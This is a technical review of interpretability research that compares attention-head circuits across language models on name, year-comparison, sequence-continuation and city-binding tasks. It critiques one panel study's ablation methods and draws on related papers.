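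Xu describes name-movers as the primary heads in GPT-2 small and contrasts them with the primary heads in Pythia and OLMo. But in the panel, the primary heads are the ones whose ablation does the most damage, and ablating GPT-2 small's name-movers does very little. The panel's screen picks five heads, so in GPT-2 small it might also pick a few of the backups. Ablating all five might then do more damage, but someone would have to run the screen on GPT-2 small to find out.

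### The panel's results

Xu's prompts all use one template, with 42 names, 6 places and 6 objects. The recipient's name comes first in half of them and the giver's in the other half. Before any ablation, the average logit difference is similar in all three models, at 4.00 for Pythia, 3.64 for OLMo and 3.95 for OLMoE. The table shows how many percentage points of top-1 accuracy each model gains or loses when Xu ablates the heads that each screen selects:

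| Model | Accuracy before | Previous-token | Induction | Name-mover | S-inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | **−82** | −1 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −17 | **−32** |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +26 | −1 | **−18** | +1 |

The largest drop in each row, in bold, comes from a different screen. Xu concludes that the models implement the task in three different ways. The drops in OLMo and OLMoE are clearly larger than those from random heads in the same layers. For Pythia's previous-token heads, Xu describes the ratio of the drop to the random-head drop as infinite but doesn't give the figures behind it.

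Pythia and OLMo lose almost the same amount without their S-inhibition heads, and both losses are well above the random average. Comparing only the largest drops hides this agreement. Xu calls the S-inhibition heads secondary in Pythia only because another screen does more damage there. The models differ most clearly in the previous-token heads, which seem to be necessary in Pythia but not in OLMo.

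Xu's ablation may also remove less information than Wang and colleagues' ablation. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, so the average contained no signal that a name was repeated. If Xu averaged over the task's own prompts, as the paper describes, the average would still contain that signal, because every prompt repeats a name.

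### Two routes through Pythia

GPT-2 small's circuit suggests that Pythia may need its previous-token heads to mark the position after the first "John" so that induction heads can find it. But removing Pythia's three induction heads lowers performance by only 1 point. Either other heads use the mark, possibly including induction heads too weak to pass the screen, or the previous-token heads contribute in some other way. The ablations can't distinguish between these explanations.

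The name-mover result is also hard to interpret. Removing the five heads that most favour the recipient's name raises Pythia's accuracy by 7 points. Xu infers that earlier layers have computed the answer by about layer 9, and that these heads attend to the recipient without contributing much.

Another of Xu's results counts against this account. Xu removed the five name-movers and the five S-inhibition heads, all in layers 8 to 13, at the same time. Accuracy fell to 37.6%, and the logit difference went from 4.00 to −0.47, so on average the giver's name scored slightly higher than the recipient's. If the previous-token heads, which Xu left in place, had determined the answer before these layers, removing later heads should not have reversed it.

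The effects of the two groups also aren't additive. Removing the S-inhibition heads lowers the score by 33 points, and removing the name-movers as well lowers it by about 20 more, even though removing the name-movers alone raises it. This would make sense if other heads could replace the name-movers only when the S-inhibition heads were there to guide them. Xu likewise describes the late heads as a second, partly redundant route to the answer. However, Xu doesn't compare removing the combined set of ten heads with removing ten random ones.

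### Choosing a name and choosing between names

In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads hardly changes accuracy but cuts the average logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. The recipient's name goes from being about 52 times as likely as the giver's to less than 3 times as likely. Xu concludes that in OLMoE the name-movers determine which token scores highest, while the S-inhibition heads control the size of the gap between the recipient and the giver.

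The 18-point drop from removing the name-movers might instead show that these heads help OLMoE produce a name at all, not that they help it pick the right one. Nearly all of OLMoE's errors on this task are function words or punctuation marks, not the wrong name. Name-movers copy names, so removing them could let more of these tokens become more likely than "Mary" even if "Mary" stays well ahead of "John". Xu reports the drop only in top-1 accuracy, which can't distinguish between these explanations. The 26-point gain from removing the previous-token heads is hard to interpret for the same reason.

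The logit difference is the better measure of the choice between two people, and by that measure OLMoE depends heavily on its S-inhibition heads. OLMoE may therefore be more like OLMo than it appears in the table. To find out which heads matter most for this choice, Xu would have to compare all four screens by logit difference, with random controls for each.

The positions of the heads do suggest one real difference from GPT-2 small, whose S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, early enough to influence all the name-movers in layers 9 and 10. The heads that Xu's screens select are in these layers:

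| Model | S-inhibition heads | Name-movers |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8, 9, 9, 12, 12 | 10, 10, 10, 11, 13 |
| OLMo 1B | 10, 11, 11, 12, 13 | 12, 12, 12, 13, 14 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8, 11, 13, 13, 13 | 9, 11, 12, 12, 12 |

In Pythia and OLMo, three of the five S-inhibition heads come before every selected name-mover, so they could do the same job as in GPT-2 small. In OLMoE, three of the five come after every selected name-mover, so they can't influence any of them. They may influence name-movers that the screen missed, or lower the giver's logit directly.

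### Which GPT-2 failed the task?

The "GPT-2 124M" that failed Xu's check on the name task preferred the right name on only 57% of prompts and had a top-1 accuracy of 13%. Xu therefore treats 1 billion parameters as the smallest size at which models in the panel can do the task, and says that smaller models can't be used to check the method.

This conflicts with other researchers' results for GPT-2 small, which has the same number of parameters. In Wang and colleagues' test, it gave the right name a higher probability than the other name on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) used a stricter score, which required the right name to be the first word the model generated. GPT-2 small still got 79.7% of 300 prompts right. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255.

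The wording of the prompts is unlikely to explain the gap. One of Wang and colleagues' templates is almost the same as Xu's but begins with "After" instead of "When". Moghadasi and Ghaderi used four templates, and accuracy on each was within 4 points of the overall figure.

The more likely explanation is that Xu tested a different model. The panel paper doesn't specify which weights it used, but its companion, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, also includes a "GPT-2 124M". That model has GPT-2 small's architecture, but it was trained from scratch using nanoGPT, a public project for training such models. The training ran for 17,600 steps on FineWeb-10B, a sample of web pages. This is the 124-million-parameter model from Xu's copying tests, not the one OpenAI released. Xu uses the same label in both papers, so the 57% almost certainly comes from this retrained model, although only Xu can confirm it.

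The original GPT-2 small can therefore do the task, and Xu's result is not evidence that models of its size can't. The mix-up also left the panel without a useful test. Researchers already know which heads GPT-2 small uses, so Xu could have run the four screens on it and checked whether they selected those heads.

### The same circuit across Pythia sizes

Other work has found that the circuit recurs within a family. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied the name task in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, a range that spans the panel's Pythia 1B. They used path patching to measure how much of each step the expected types of head account for:

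share explained = effect of the expected heads / effect of all heads that could act at that step

Name-movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the logits. The shares were generally above 50% for the two earlier steps, in which S-inhibition heads influence the name-movers and repeat-detecting heads feed into the S-inhibition heads. A head counted as repeat-detecting if its induction or duplicate-token score was above average, which is a loose standard.

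The shares stayed steady through 300 billion tokens of training, even when individual heads changed function. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the model continued to do the task. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is more stable than the heads that carry it out.

They also found that name-movers appear after 2 to 8 billion training tokens, whatever the model's size. This may explain why the retrained GPT-2 performed so badly. If it made no more than one pass through its 10-billion-token dataset, its training may have ended before the ability fully developed. Pythia-160M did learn the task, which is further evidence that a model doesn't need a billion parameters to learn it.

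The Pythia circuit differs from GPT-2 small's. Copy-suppression heads attend to earlier words that the model is already likely to predict, and lower those words' logits. These heads hurt performance in GPT-2 small, where they lower the logit of the correct name, but help in Pythia, where they mainly lower the logit of the name that appears more often, which is the giver's. The circuit in Pythia-160M also has no duplicate-token heads, so it depends on induction heads to detect the repeated name, while the larger models use both.

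The panel's labels could also mistake copy-suppression heads for S-inhibition heads. A head that attends to "John" and lowers that name's logit would pass Xu's S-inhibition screen, although it functions differently from the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. Xu describes OLMo's heads as lowering the giver's logit, which sounds more like copy suppression, but did not measure the heads' outputs.

### Why both findings can hold

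Tigges and colleagues found that name-movers are among the main direct contributors to Pythia's answer, while Xu found that removing them helps slightly. Nearly the same apparent disagreement occurs within GPT-2 small, where the name-movers have the largest direct effect but removing them reduces the logit difference by only 5%. Path patching measures what a head contributes while the other heads stay fixed, whereas ablation measures how well the model does after the other heads have responded to the removal. The studies also chose their heads differently, since Tigges and colleagues required a name-mover to copy names and Xu required only that it attend to the right one.

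The stability within Pythia is also compatible with the differences between Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, because all the Pythia models share their training data and most of their design. Tigges and colleagues say they can't tell whether their results extend beyond that family. They left OLMo out because it lacked the training checkpoints they needed.

A model can identify the recipient without the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Adhikari (2025) trained small transformers on a symbolic version of the task, and one with a single layer, two attention heads and no feed-forward blocks solved it perfectly. Heads in the same layer can't use each other's output, so this model can't contain GPT-2 small's chain of heads. However, models trained on ordinary text have to learn much more than a symbolic puzzle requires, which may lead them to develop similar heads even when they are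 trained separately.

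## Comparing numbers and continuing sequences

Unlike in the name task, the right answer in the panel's greater-than and successor tasks doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model has to work out a later year or the next item in a list. Attention heads may supply the numbers or words needed for this without computing the answer, which limits what a test of heads alone can show.

### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

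Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". They used two scores. Write Y for the last two digits of the starting year (here 32) and p(y) for the probability the model gives to the two-digit ending y:

probability difference = the sum of p(y) for y above Y − the sum of p(y) for y up to Y

cutoff sharpness = p(Y + 1) − p(Y − 1)

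Cutoff sharpness helps detect whether a model ignores the starting year. A model that always answered "99" would have a perfect probability difference, but its cutoff sharpness would almost always be zero. Over 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on probability difference and 6.0% on cutoff sharpness, so it does use the starting year.

The researchers traced the circuit with path patching, using altered prompts in which the starting year ended in "01". They found seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the feed-forward blocks of layers 8 to 11. For the prompt above, these work as follows:

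1. At the final "17", the heads attend to "32" and copy it to that position. Multiplying a head's output by the unembedding matrix shows that it raises the logit of "32" itself more than that of any other token.
2. The block in layer 8 processes this information mainly for the later blocks.
3. The blocks in layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of years above 32. The block in layer 11 does the same for roughly the next 50 years.

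The heads therefore pass along the number, and the feed-forward blocks compare it. No single neuron in the layer 10 block computes "greater than", because each one raises or lowers the scores of a fixed set of years. But the combined effects of the ten most important neurons, out of 3,072, roughly produce the right pattern.

When Hanna and colleagues ran everything outside the circuit on the "01" prompts, the model kept 89.5% of its probability difference. When they instead ran the circuit on the "01" prompts and everything else on the original prompts, the figure fell to −36.6%, which means the model mostly predicted years that were too early.

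The circuit isn't a general tool for arithmetic. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts years after 32. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", the model uses different components and repeats "32".

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a similar split between attention heads and feed-forward neurons when a model compares two numbers. Attention heads copy the first number to the position of the second, feed-forward neurons compare the two within limited ranges, and later neurons combine the results. If the panel's models also work this way, disabling heads tests only how the starting year reaches the final position. Two models could move it there through different heads and then compare it with the possible endings in the same way.

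Tigges and colleagues found signs of a common greater-than circuit across Pythia sizes. Whatever the model's size, the ability to do the task appeared just after induction heads formed and at about the same time as successor heads, which are described below. The number of components in the circuit increased with model size, with a correlation of 0.9.

### The year task in the panel

In the four-task panel, Xu selected the five heads in each model that attend most from the final "17" to the last two digits of the starting year. The logit difference for this task is the average logit of the endings above the starting year minus the average logit of those below it. The table shows changes after ablation, with a dash where Xu gives the value only in a chart.

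| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Five greater-than heads: change in accuracy | −68.6 | −0.6 | −4.6 |
| Previous-token heads: change in accuracy | 0 | −0.2 | −6.0 |
| Logit difference before | 4.3 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Five greater-than heads: change in logit difference | – | −1.98 | −2.33 |
| Previous-token heads: change in logit difference | – | – | −2.21 |

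The Pythia result is strong. Five heads account for nearly all the damage, while random heads from the same layers cause none.

OLMo's result is harder to interpret because any later year counts as correct, and the starting years end in 02 to 88. A model that always answered "89" would therefore score 100% without using the starting year, and one that always answered "29" would score about 31%, which is Pythia's score after the ablation. OLMo may keep its accuracy because other heads still supply the starting year. But it may also have lost that information and defaulted to late endings, which are usually correct. Cutoff sharpness would help distinguish these explanations, but the panel doesn't include it.

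Ablating the five heads reduces the logit difference by similar amounts in OLMo (about 40%) and OLMoE (about 49%). Both models seem to use heads that attend to the starting year, as Pythia does. Xu also charts how ablating five random heads from the same layers changes the logit difference, but compares ten random draws only on accuracy, so it isn't clear how much the change in logit difference varies between random sets.

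Xu names the previous-token heads as OLMoE's primary cause on this task, but the greater-than heads have a similar effect. Accuracy drops by 30 of the 500 prompts for the eight previous-token heads and by 23 for the five greater-than heads. By logit difference, the greater-than heads have a slightly larger effect. The OLMoE result is one of three behind Xu's hypothesis that circuits in mixture-of-experts models are based on previous-token heads.

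#### An induction prompt in disguise

The two sets of heads may also belong to one circuit. In "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the final "17" repeats the "17" in "1732", where the next token is "32". A head that attends from the final position to the starting year is therefore also attending to the induction target.

The lists of selected heads fit this. The five greater-than heads in each model include all three of OLMo's induction heads, two of OLMoE's four and one of Pythia's three. Pythia's strongest induction head is missing from its list, and the reason may be that this head behaves differently on ordinary sentences than on the artificial sequences used to classify it. That is more likely than Xu's suggestion that induction and the year task have different targets, because in these prompts the target is the same token.

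If OLMoE finds the starting year by induction, its previous-token heads would mark "32" as preceded by "17", and its greater-than heads would use that information. Ablating either set would then disrupt the same process, so asking which set is primary would make little sense. Pythia loses no accuracy without its previous-token heads, so its five heads can apparently find the starting year without them. The models may therefore differ, though a test that measures only accuracy could miss a partial loss.

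### Asking six models which number is larger

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) used a different prompt, partly to avoid this kind of induction. They asked models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and compared the logits of "Yes" and "No". They tested four Qwen models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered at least 98% of 1,000 random questions correctly.

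The researchers concluded that the Qwen models share a circuit in which one or two heads in a late layer write the answer, while in Llama and Gemma many components contribute, starting in earlier layers. They used several methods, and the evidence varies between parts of this conclusion.

#### Patching every head

The researchers paired each question whose answer is "Yes", such as "Is 1987 > 1923?", with the same question with the numbers swapped, which makes the answer "No". They then used activation patching, putting one component's output from the original question into a run on the swapped one, and measured how far the model moved back towards "Yes":

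recovery = (z(patched) − z(swapped)) / (z(original) − z(swapped))

Here z is the difference between the logits of the two answers. A score of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the original answer. The table gives the highest scores for single heads at the final position. The last column is the top head's score divided by the sum of the ten highest scores, a rough measure of how concentrated the effect is.

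| Model | Layers | Top head (layer.head) | Top score | Second | Third | Top head's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17.1 | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.167 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24.5 | 0.371 | 0.204 | 0.073 | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22.5 | 0.332 | 0.168 | 0.161 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18.15 | 0.217 | 0.126 | 0.118 | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 15.4 | 0.232 | 0.090 | 0.065 | 34% |
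| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 25.8 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.068 | 16% |

Llama's top head stands out sharply from the rest but Gemma's does not, whereas Bhardia and colleagues say that the top heads do not stand out sharply in either model. Llama's top head scores 0.232 and the next scores 0.090. This ratio of 2.6 is larger than in any of the Qwen models, including Qwen2.5-7B, the closest to Llama in size, where it is 1.7. Llama's top head also has a larger share of the ten highest scores than the top head in three of the four Qwen models.

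The researchers left Llama out of their later tests because they found no clear set of heads to examine in it. The study therefore doesn't show whether Llama has a chain of heads like those in the Qwen models.

The researchers repeated the patching test on Qwen2.5-3B with numbers of two, four and eight digits, and heads 24.5 and 24.7 ranked first and second each time.

#### Where the answer becomes readable

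The stronger evidence for a difference between families comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Bhardia and colleagues plotted a model's internal vectors for the "Yes" and "No" questions along the top two directions and checked whether the two kinds of question formed separate groups.

In Qwen2.5-3B, the groups overlap in the residual stream entering layer 24, but they are separate in the outputs of heads 24.5 and 24.7 and in the residual stream entering layer 25. The same change occurs in the other three Qwen models at the layer of their top heads. In Llama, the groups are already separate in the residual stream entering layer 13, two layers before its top head. In Gemma, they begin to separate around layer 18, seven layers before its top head.

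The answer becomes visible 61% to 67% of the way through the Qwen models but only 41% to 43% of the way through Llama and Gemma. The researchers infer that the Qwen heads create the "greater than" signal, while the top heads in Llama and Gemma pass on or amplify an existing one.

The plots can't establish that the Qwen heads create the signal, because they show only the two directions with the most variation of any kind, and the answer could be present earlier in a direction that varies less. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, would search for the direction that best predicts the answer. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) applied such probes to seven open models and found that their internal states seem to contain the result of a comparison as well as the two numbers. In four of the models, a probe trained to predict which number was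 larger did much better than comparing separate estimates of each number. Running a probe on the layers before layer 24 in Qwen2.5-3B would be a stricter test of when the answer first appears.

A pattern in such a plot may also contribute little to the model's answer. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that the vectors entering the feed-forward blocks were neatly ordered by starting year along the top two directions. When they removed those directions, performance hardly changed.

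Another explanation is that the Qwen heads copy the answer rather than compute it. The feed-forward blocks could finish the comparison at the position of the second number, and a head in layer 24 could then copy the result to the end of the prompt. If the researchers plotted the vectors at the final position, where they patched the heads, the groups would separate at that layer. Llama and Gemma might do the same comparison but copy the result earlier. The groups would then separate at different layers in the plots even if all three families compare numbers the same way.

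#### Steering the heads

To test whether the heads affect the answer, Bhardia and colleagues added a multiple of a head's top principal direction to its output. The gap between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" changed roughly in proportion to the amount added, and large additions often reversed the answer.

This shows that the later layers respond to the direction, which a plot alone cannot show. But the researchers don't compare the effect with that of adding a random direction of the same size, or of steering a head that scored poorly in the patching test. So it isn't clear how much the effect depends on these particular heads and directions.

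#### Tracing connections between heads

The researchers used path patching to find which earlier heads influence the top ones. In Qwen2.5-3B, head 20.12 is the main influence, with an effect of 0.149 through head 24.5 and 0.105 through head 24.7. In Qwen3-1.7B, head 15.9 has the same role, with effects of 0.246 and 0.153 through that model's top two heads. Head 15.9 depends in turn on head 13.11, with an effect of 0.404.

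These results are good evidence that the two smallest Qwen models have a similar chain of heads. They also make it less likely that the comparison begins in layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B or layer 17 of Qwen3-1.7B. Swapping the two numbers changes what the earlier heads write, and that change affects the answer, so the earlier heads must carry either part of the result or information about which number came first.

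The chain is much weaker in the larger Qwen models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest reported input to the top head comes from layer 0, with an effect of 0.043. In Qwen3-4B, no reported connection has an effect above 0.019. The table of connections for Qwen3-4B also lists head 22.6 instead of the top head, 22.5, so either the table contains a mistake or the researchers traced a different head.

Bhardia and colleagues also looked for the neurons that most directly raise the logit of "Yes" or "No". In Qwen2.5-3B, head 24.5 contributes most to the strongest "Yes" neuron and head 24.7 to the strongest "No" neuron, so the circuit seems to split into two branches. They say this structure is consistent across the Qwen models, but they give neuron results for only two of them. In Qwen3-1.7B, the head that contributes most to the strongest "No" neuron is 17.9, which isn't among that model's ten highest-ranked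 heads.

#### What could explain the family difference

The study has no comparison with random heads. This matters less for patching than for ablation, because the researchers patched every head and could compare the heads' scores directly. But they report averages without any measure of spread, so it's unclear whether a small gap, such as Gemma's 0.083 versus 0.070, would appear again with a new set of questions. They also didn't ablate the top heads, so the models might answer correctly without them.

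The models also differ in tokenizer and size. Llama's tokenizer groups up to three digits into one token, while the Qwen and Gemma tokenizers give each digit its own token. For most pairs of four-digit numbers, Llama can therefore find the larger one by comparing a single pair of tokens, which might let it finish earlier. Tokenization can't explain why the answer also appears early in Gemma. Llama and Gemma are the two largest models, but Qwen2.5-7B is nearly as large as Llama and still follows the Qwen pattern.

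The choice of altered prompt could also affect which circuits a study finds. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that different altered prompts for the same task can lead to systematically different circuits. Bhardia and colleagues used only prompts with swapped numbers, whereas the GPT-2 study replaced one number with "01".

The study's best-supported finding is that the answer becomes visible later in the four Qwen models than in Llama and Gemma. The claim that Llama spreads the comparison over many heads has little support, because the study's patching scores for Llama suggest the opposite.

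### Successor heads

Continuing a sequence requires a model to turn "Friday" into "Saturday" or 41 into 42. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found attention heads that do this. They defined the heads by what they write, regardless of where they attend. To test a head on "Monday", they computed:

scores = unembedding × O × V × (output of the first feed-forward block for "Monday")

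O and V are the head's output and value matrices. The result shows which tokens the head would promote if it attended only to "Monday". The head passes if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. The researchers ran this test on eight kinds of sequence, including numbers up to 200, number words, days, months and letters. They called a head a successor head if it passed for more than half of all the tokens.

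"Successor Heads: Recurring, Interpretable Attention Heads in the Wild" reports successor heads, which turn an item in a sequence into the next one, in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Not every model has one, since no head in GPT-2 Large passes the paper's test. The paper describes its findings as evidence for weak universality. They are stronger evidence than a shared attention pattern would be, because the heads make the same change to the information they read.

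The heads also seem to read numbers in a similar form in different models. Gould and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features in Pythia-1.4B that represent a number's last digit. One feature is active for "2", "32" and "172", and also for "February" and "second". Changing these features changed a head's answer. Replacing the feature for 5 in "fifth" with the one for 7 made the head promote "eighth". The same last-digit structure appeared in Pythia-2.8B and in a GPT-2 medium model. These edits didn't work for days or letters, so the heads must increment those another way.

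Successor heads are also active in ordinary text. The researchers collected 64 prompts that required the next label in a numbered list, such as "[^3" after an earlier "[^2]". In every prompt, Pythia-1.4B's successor head made a larger direct contribution to the right answer than any other head. This was measured with everything else unchanged, so it doesn't show that the model would fail without the successor head.

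Successor heads might also help with the year task, because they favour later items over earlier ones even when the later item isn't the next in order. Tigges and colleagues treated them as part of Pythia's greater-than circuit. As with name-movers, the main successor head can change during training. In Pythia-160M, it was head 5.9 for most of training, but that head lost the behaviour towards the end, just as head 11.0 became better at it.

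### Why the panel's screen misses successor heads

Xu instead looked for successor heads by their attention, selecting the five heads in each model whose attention from the last item to itself was strongest relative to other positions.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected heads (layer.head) | 3.5, 2.1, 8.5, 1.4, 7.0 | 0.2, 0.10, 0.1, 0.0, 0.13 | 0.15, 0.14, 10.5, 7.10, 1.4 |
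| Top head's attention to the last item | 7% | 98% | 95% |
| Accuracy before | 78.8% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| Selected heads ablated | −38.1 | −80.5 | −1.7 |
| Previous-token heads ablated | −28.0 | – | −57.6 |

Pythia's top selected head puts 91% of its attention on the item before the last one. It behaves like a previous-token head and ranks highly only because it gives almost no attention to anything else. Xu concludes that Pythia's successor mechanism has a different structure, but the screen may have missed Pythia's successor heads. Gould and colleagues report that all the Pythia models they tested with at least 1 billion parameters had a head that could increment Roman numerals, which they had kept out of their original test.

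In OLMo, all five selected heads are in layer 0, so they cannot be successor heads as Gould and colleagues define them. A successor head reads the output of the first feed-forward block, but OLMo's layer 0 heads run before that block. The selected heads attend strongly to the last item, but probably as part of the general processing that every token needs. This would also explain why removing random heads from the same layer does so much damage.

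The large drops from these two sets are therefore weak evidence about whether the models use different types of successor head. A better comparison would apply the 2023 study's test to every head in all three models, then ablate the heads that pass.

The negative result is firmer for OLMoE. Removing its five selected heads changes the answer on a net of only two of the 118 prompts, so it can continue sequences without them. The test can't show whether any of its other heads are true successor heads.

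### Previous-token heads and sequences

The 57.6-point drop in OLMoE amounts to 68 prompts and is the largest effect of previous-token heads on either number task. The drop is unlikely to be entirely due to chance, but Xu publishes no figures for random heads matched to this set, so it is unclear how much of it is specific to previous-token heads.

These heads could help a model continue a sequence. A successor head can promote "Saturday" after "Friday", but in ordinary text something else usually follows "Friday". Detecting "Thursday" just before it would indicate that the text is in the middle of a list. A model could therefore need both types of head, and a large loss in performance from removing one type wouldn't mean that the model lacked the other.

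Pythia may depend on previous-token heads in a similar way. Ablating them lowers its score by 28 points, and the top head in its "successor" set also attends to the previous item. If that head belongs to both sets, some of the loss in each ablation comes from removing the same head. Xu counts Pythia and OLMoE as using different primary heads on this task, but the results fit at least as well with both models relying on the previous item.

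## Recalling which city belongs to which name

The last of the panel's four tasks requires a model to match each city to the right name. In "Mary lives in Paris. John lives in Rome. Mary lives in", both cities appear, and the model has to complete the sentence with the one that goes with Mary. Researchers call this variable binding, because the model has to bind a value (the city) to a variable (the name) using only the given text.

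Copying repeated text isn't enough for this task. At the final "in", an induction head copies what followed an earlier "in", but "Paris" follows one and "Rome" follows the other. The preceding word is "lives" both times, so it doesn't help. Before the city, the two sentences differ only in the name, three tokens back, so the model needs some way to link the name to the city. A model that always repeated one of the cities without linking it to a name would be right half the time, because Xu asks about each person in half of the 500 prompts.

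### Can Pythia do the task?

| Before any ablation | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right city is the top prediction | 49.0% | 79.0% | 91.0% |
| Right city scores above the other city | 73.2% | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Average logit difference | 0.39 | 1.54 | 1.15 |

OLMo and OLMoE are equally good at choosing between the two cities. OLMo's top-1 accuracy is 12 points lower because its top prediction is more often neither city.

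When the choice is limited to the two cities, Pythia is right on 73.2% of prompts, more than ten standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. Xu describes its 49% when any token is allowed as "essentially chance", but 50% is the wrong benchmark there because Pythia answers with a third token on at least 24% of prompts.

Pythia's score may also understate how well it represents which city belongs to which name. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied almost the same task and found that models favour whichever answer comes later in the text. They corrected for this by subtracting each answer's typical log-probability before scoring. Xu does not, so some of Pythia's errors could come from a general bias towards one position.

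Other work on the Pythia family supports this. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models six pairs to remember and trained probes to read the right answer from their internal vectors. In the reported Pythia models with at least 1 billion parameters, the probes were 65% to 71% accurate, against 17% for guessing among the six. After training, Pythia 1.4B answered 272 of 400 prompts wrongly, but a probe found the right answer on 225 of those. Pushing the model's internal vectors towards the probe's answer raised the model's accuracy from 32% to 75%.

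*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026), by the same researchers, measures how recall declines as the number of pairs grows. Pythia 1B recalled a single pair more than 91% of the time, so it can repeat a value from the text. In five other Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, recall fell halfway to chance at three to six pairs. These models' ability to keep pairs apart seems real but fragile.

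### Five heads that hinder Pythia

The best evidence that Pythia 1B can do the task is that its accuracy rose from 49.0% to 86.4% when Xu removed the five heads that attend most to the right city. The logit difference also rose, from 0.39 to 1.43. Removing those heads should have made the model worse, and removing five random heads from the same layers did lower accuracy, by 7.6 points.

The gain can't come only from Pythia giving fewer third-token answers. After the ablation, the right city must beat the other one on at least 86.4% of prompts, up from 73.2%. The ablation also can't supply the link between name and city, since the replacement output is the same for every prompt and contains nothing about where Mary lives. The rest of the network must already have had that information, and the five heads were interfering with its use.

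Xu traces the problem to attention sinks. Four of the five heads (8.5, 8.7, 12.1 and 13.1) were classified as first-token heads using artificial sequences. Xu argues that what these heads write from the first token competes with the computation of the city. Removing any one of the five alone raises accuracy by 13 to 23 points.

Two details count against the sink explanation. On the city prompts, the heads put at least half of their attention on the two cities, with 30% to 40% on the right one and 20% to 34% on the other. Removing the fifth head, 7.2, also helps, even though it is an induction-type head.

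The heads could instead be suppressing the words they attend to, as the copy-suppression heads that Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia do. A head that lowered the scores of both cities, and the right one slightly more, would narrow the gap between them and also let other tokens score highest. Suppression would fit the roles of some of these heads in the name task. Heads 8.7 and 12.1 are in Pythia's S-inhibition set for that task, where lowering the score of the giver's name, which they attend to, would help. Head 8.5 fits less well, because it is in the set that Pythia needs for the year task. Knowing what these heads write would distinguish the two explanations, but Xu measured only where they attend.

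### Leaving out the sinks

Xu's first remedy was to rerun the screen without the first-token heads. In Pythia, this selected heads 0.2, 4.4, 7.0, 7.2 and 13.3, and removing them lowered accuracy by 16.2 points, to 32.8%. Xu concludes that the filter recovered the real circuit.

That conclusion needs some caution. Heads 4.4 and 7.0 are two of Pythia's three induction heads, and removing those three alone causes a 13.8-point drop, so the filter may mostly have selected induction heads again. The new set still contains head 7.2, one of the five hinderers. Xu gives no random comparison for this set, which includes a head from layer 0, where random ablations can be destructive.

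Filtering fails in the other two models. All five of OLMo's selected heads are first-token heads, as are most heads in that model, and removing them lowers accuracy by 26.6 points. Removing the heads that replace them after filtering lowers it by only 0.8 points. In OLMoE, removing the filtered set raises accuracy by 3 points. A head's class on artificial text is therefore a poor predictor of whether it helps with this task.

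### Removing heads one at a time

Xu's more general recommendation is to ablate each selected head separately. A head helps if accuracy falls without it and hinders if accuracy rises. In OLMo, this shows that the five selected heads don't all do the same thing:

| OLMo head removed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 14.15 | −17 |
| 12.8 | −10 |
| 13.1 | −6 |
| 2.7 | +0.4 |
| 12.9 | +13 |
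| **Sum of the five changes** | **−19.6** |
| **All five removed together** | **−26.6** |

The group result alone would have hidden head 12.9, which hinders nearly as much as the strongest helper helps.

The panel's figures don't support Xu's claim that a group's effect is approximately the sum of its heads' separate effects. In OLMo, removing the group does more damage than the sum predicts, possibly because head 12.9 does harm only by opposing the other heads, so removing it brings no benefit once they are gone. In Pythia, the mismatch is larger and in the other direction. The five separate gains add up to at least 75 points, twice the 37.4 points gained from removing all five heads together, and Pythia had only 51 points left to gain. The separate removals probably correct many of the same prompts.

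A single-head test therefore shows what a head does while all the others are working. It can miss a head that has a backup, like the name-movers in GPT-2 small. It can also disagree with a group test. Head 7.2, for example, hinders the task when tested alone but belongs to a group whose removal hurts performance. Researchers could check for this by also removing every head in the group except one, to see what that head contributes without the others.

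In OLMoE, removing the selected heads one at a time changes the score by only −3 to +1.2 points. Removing all five lowers it by 9.2 points, not much more than the drop of about 6 from removing a random set. The heads selected by the city screen don't seem to be the ones that matter most in this model.
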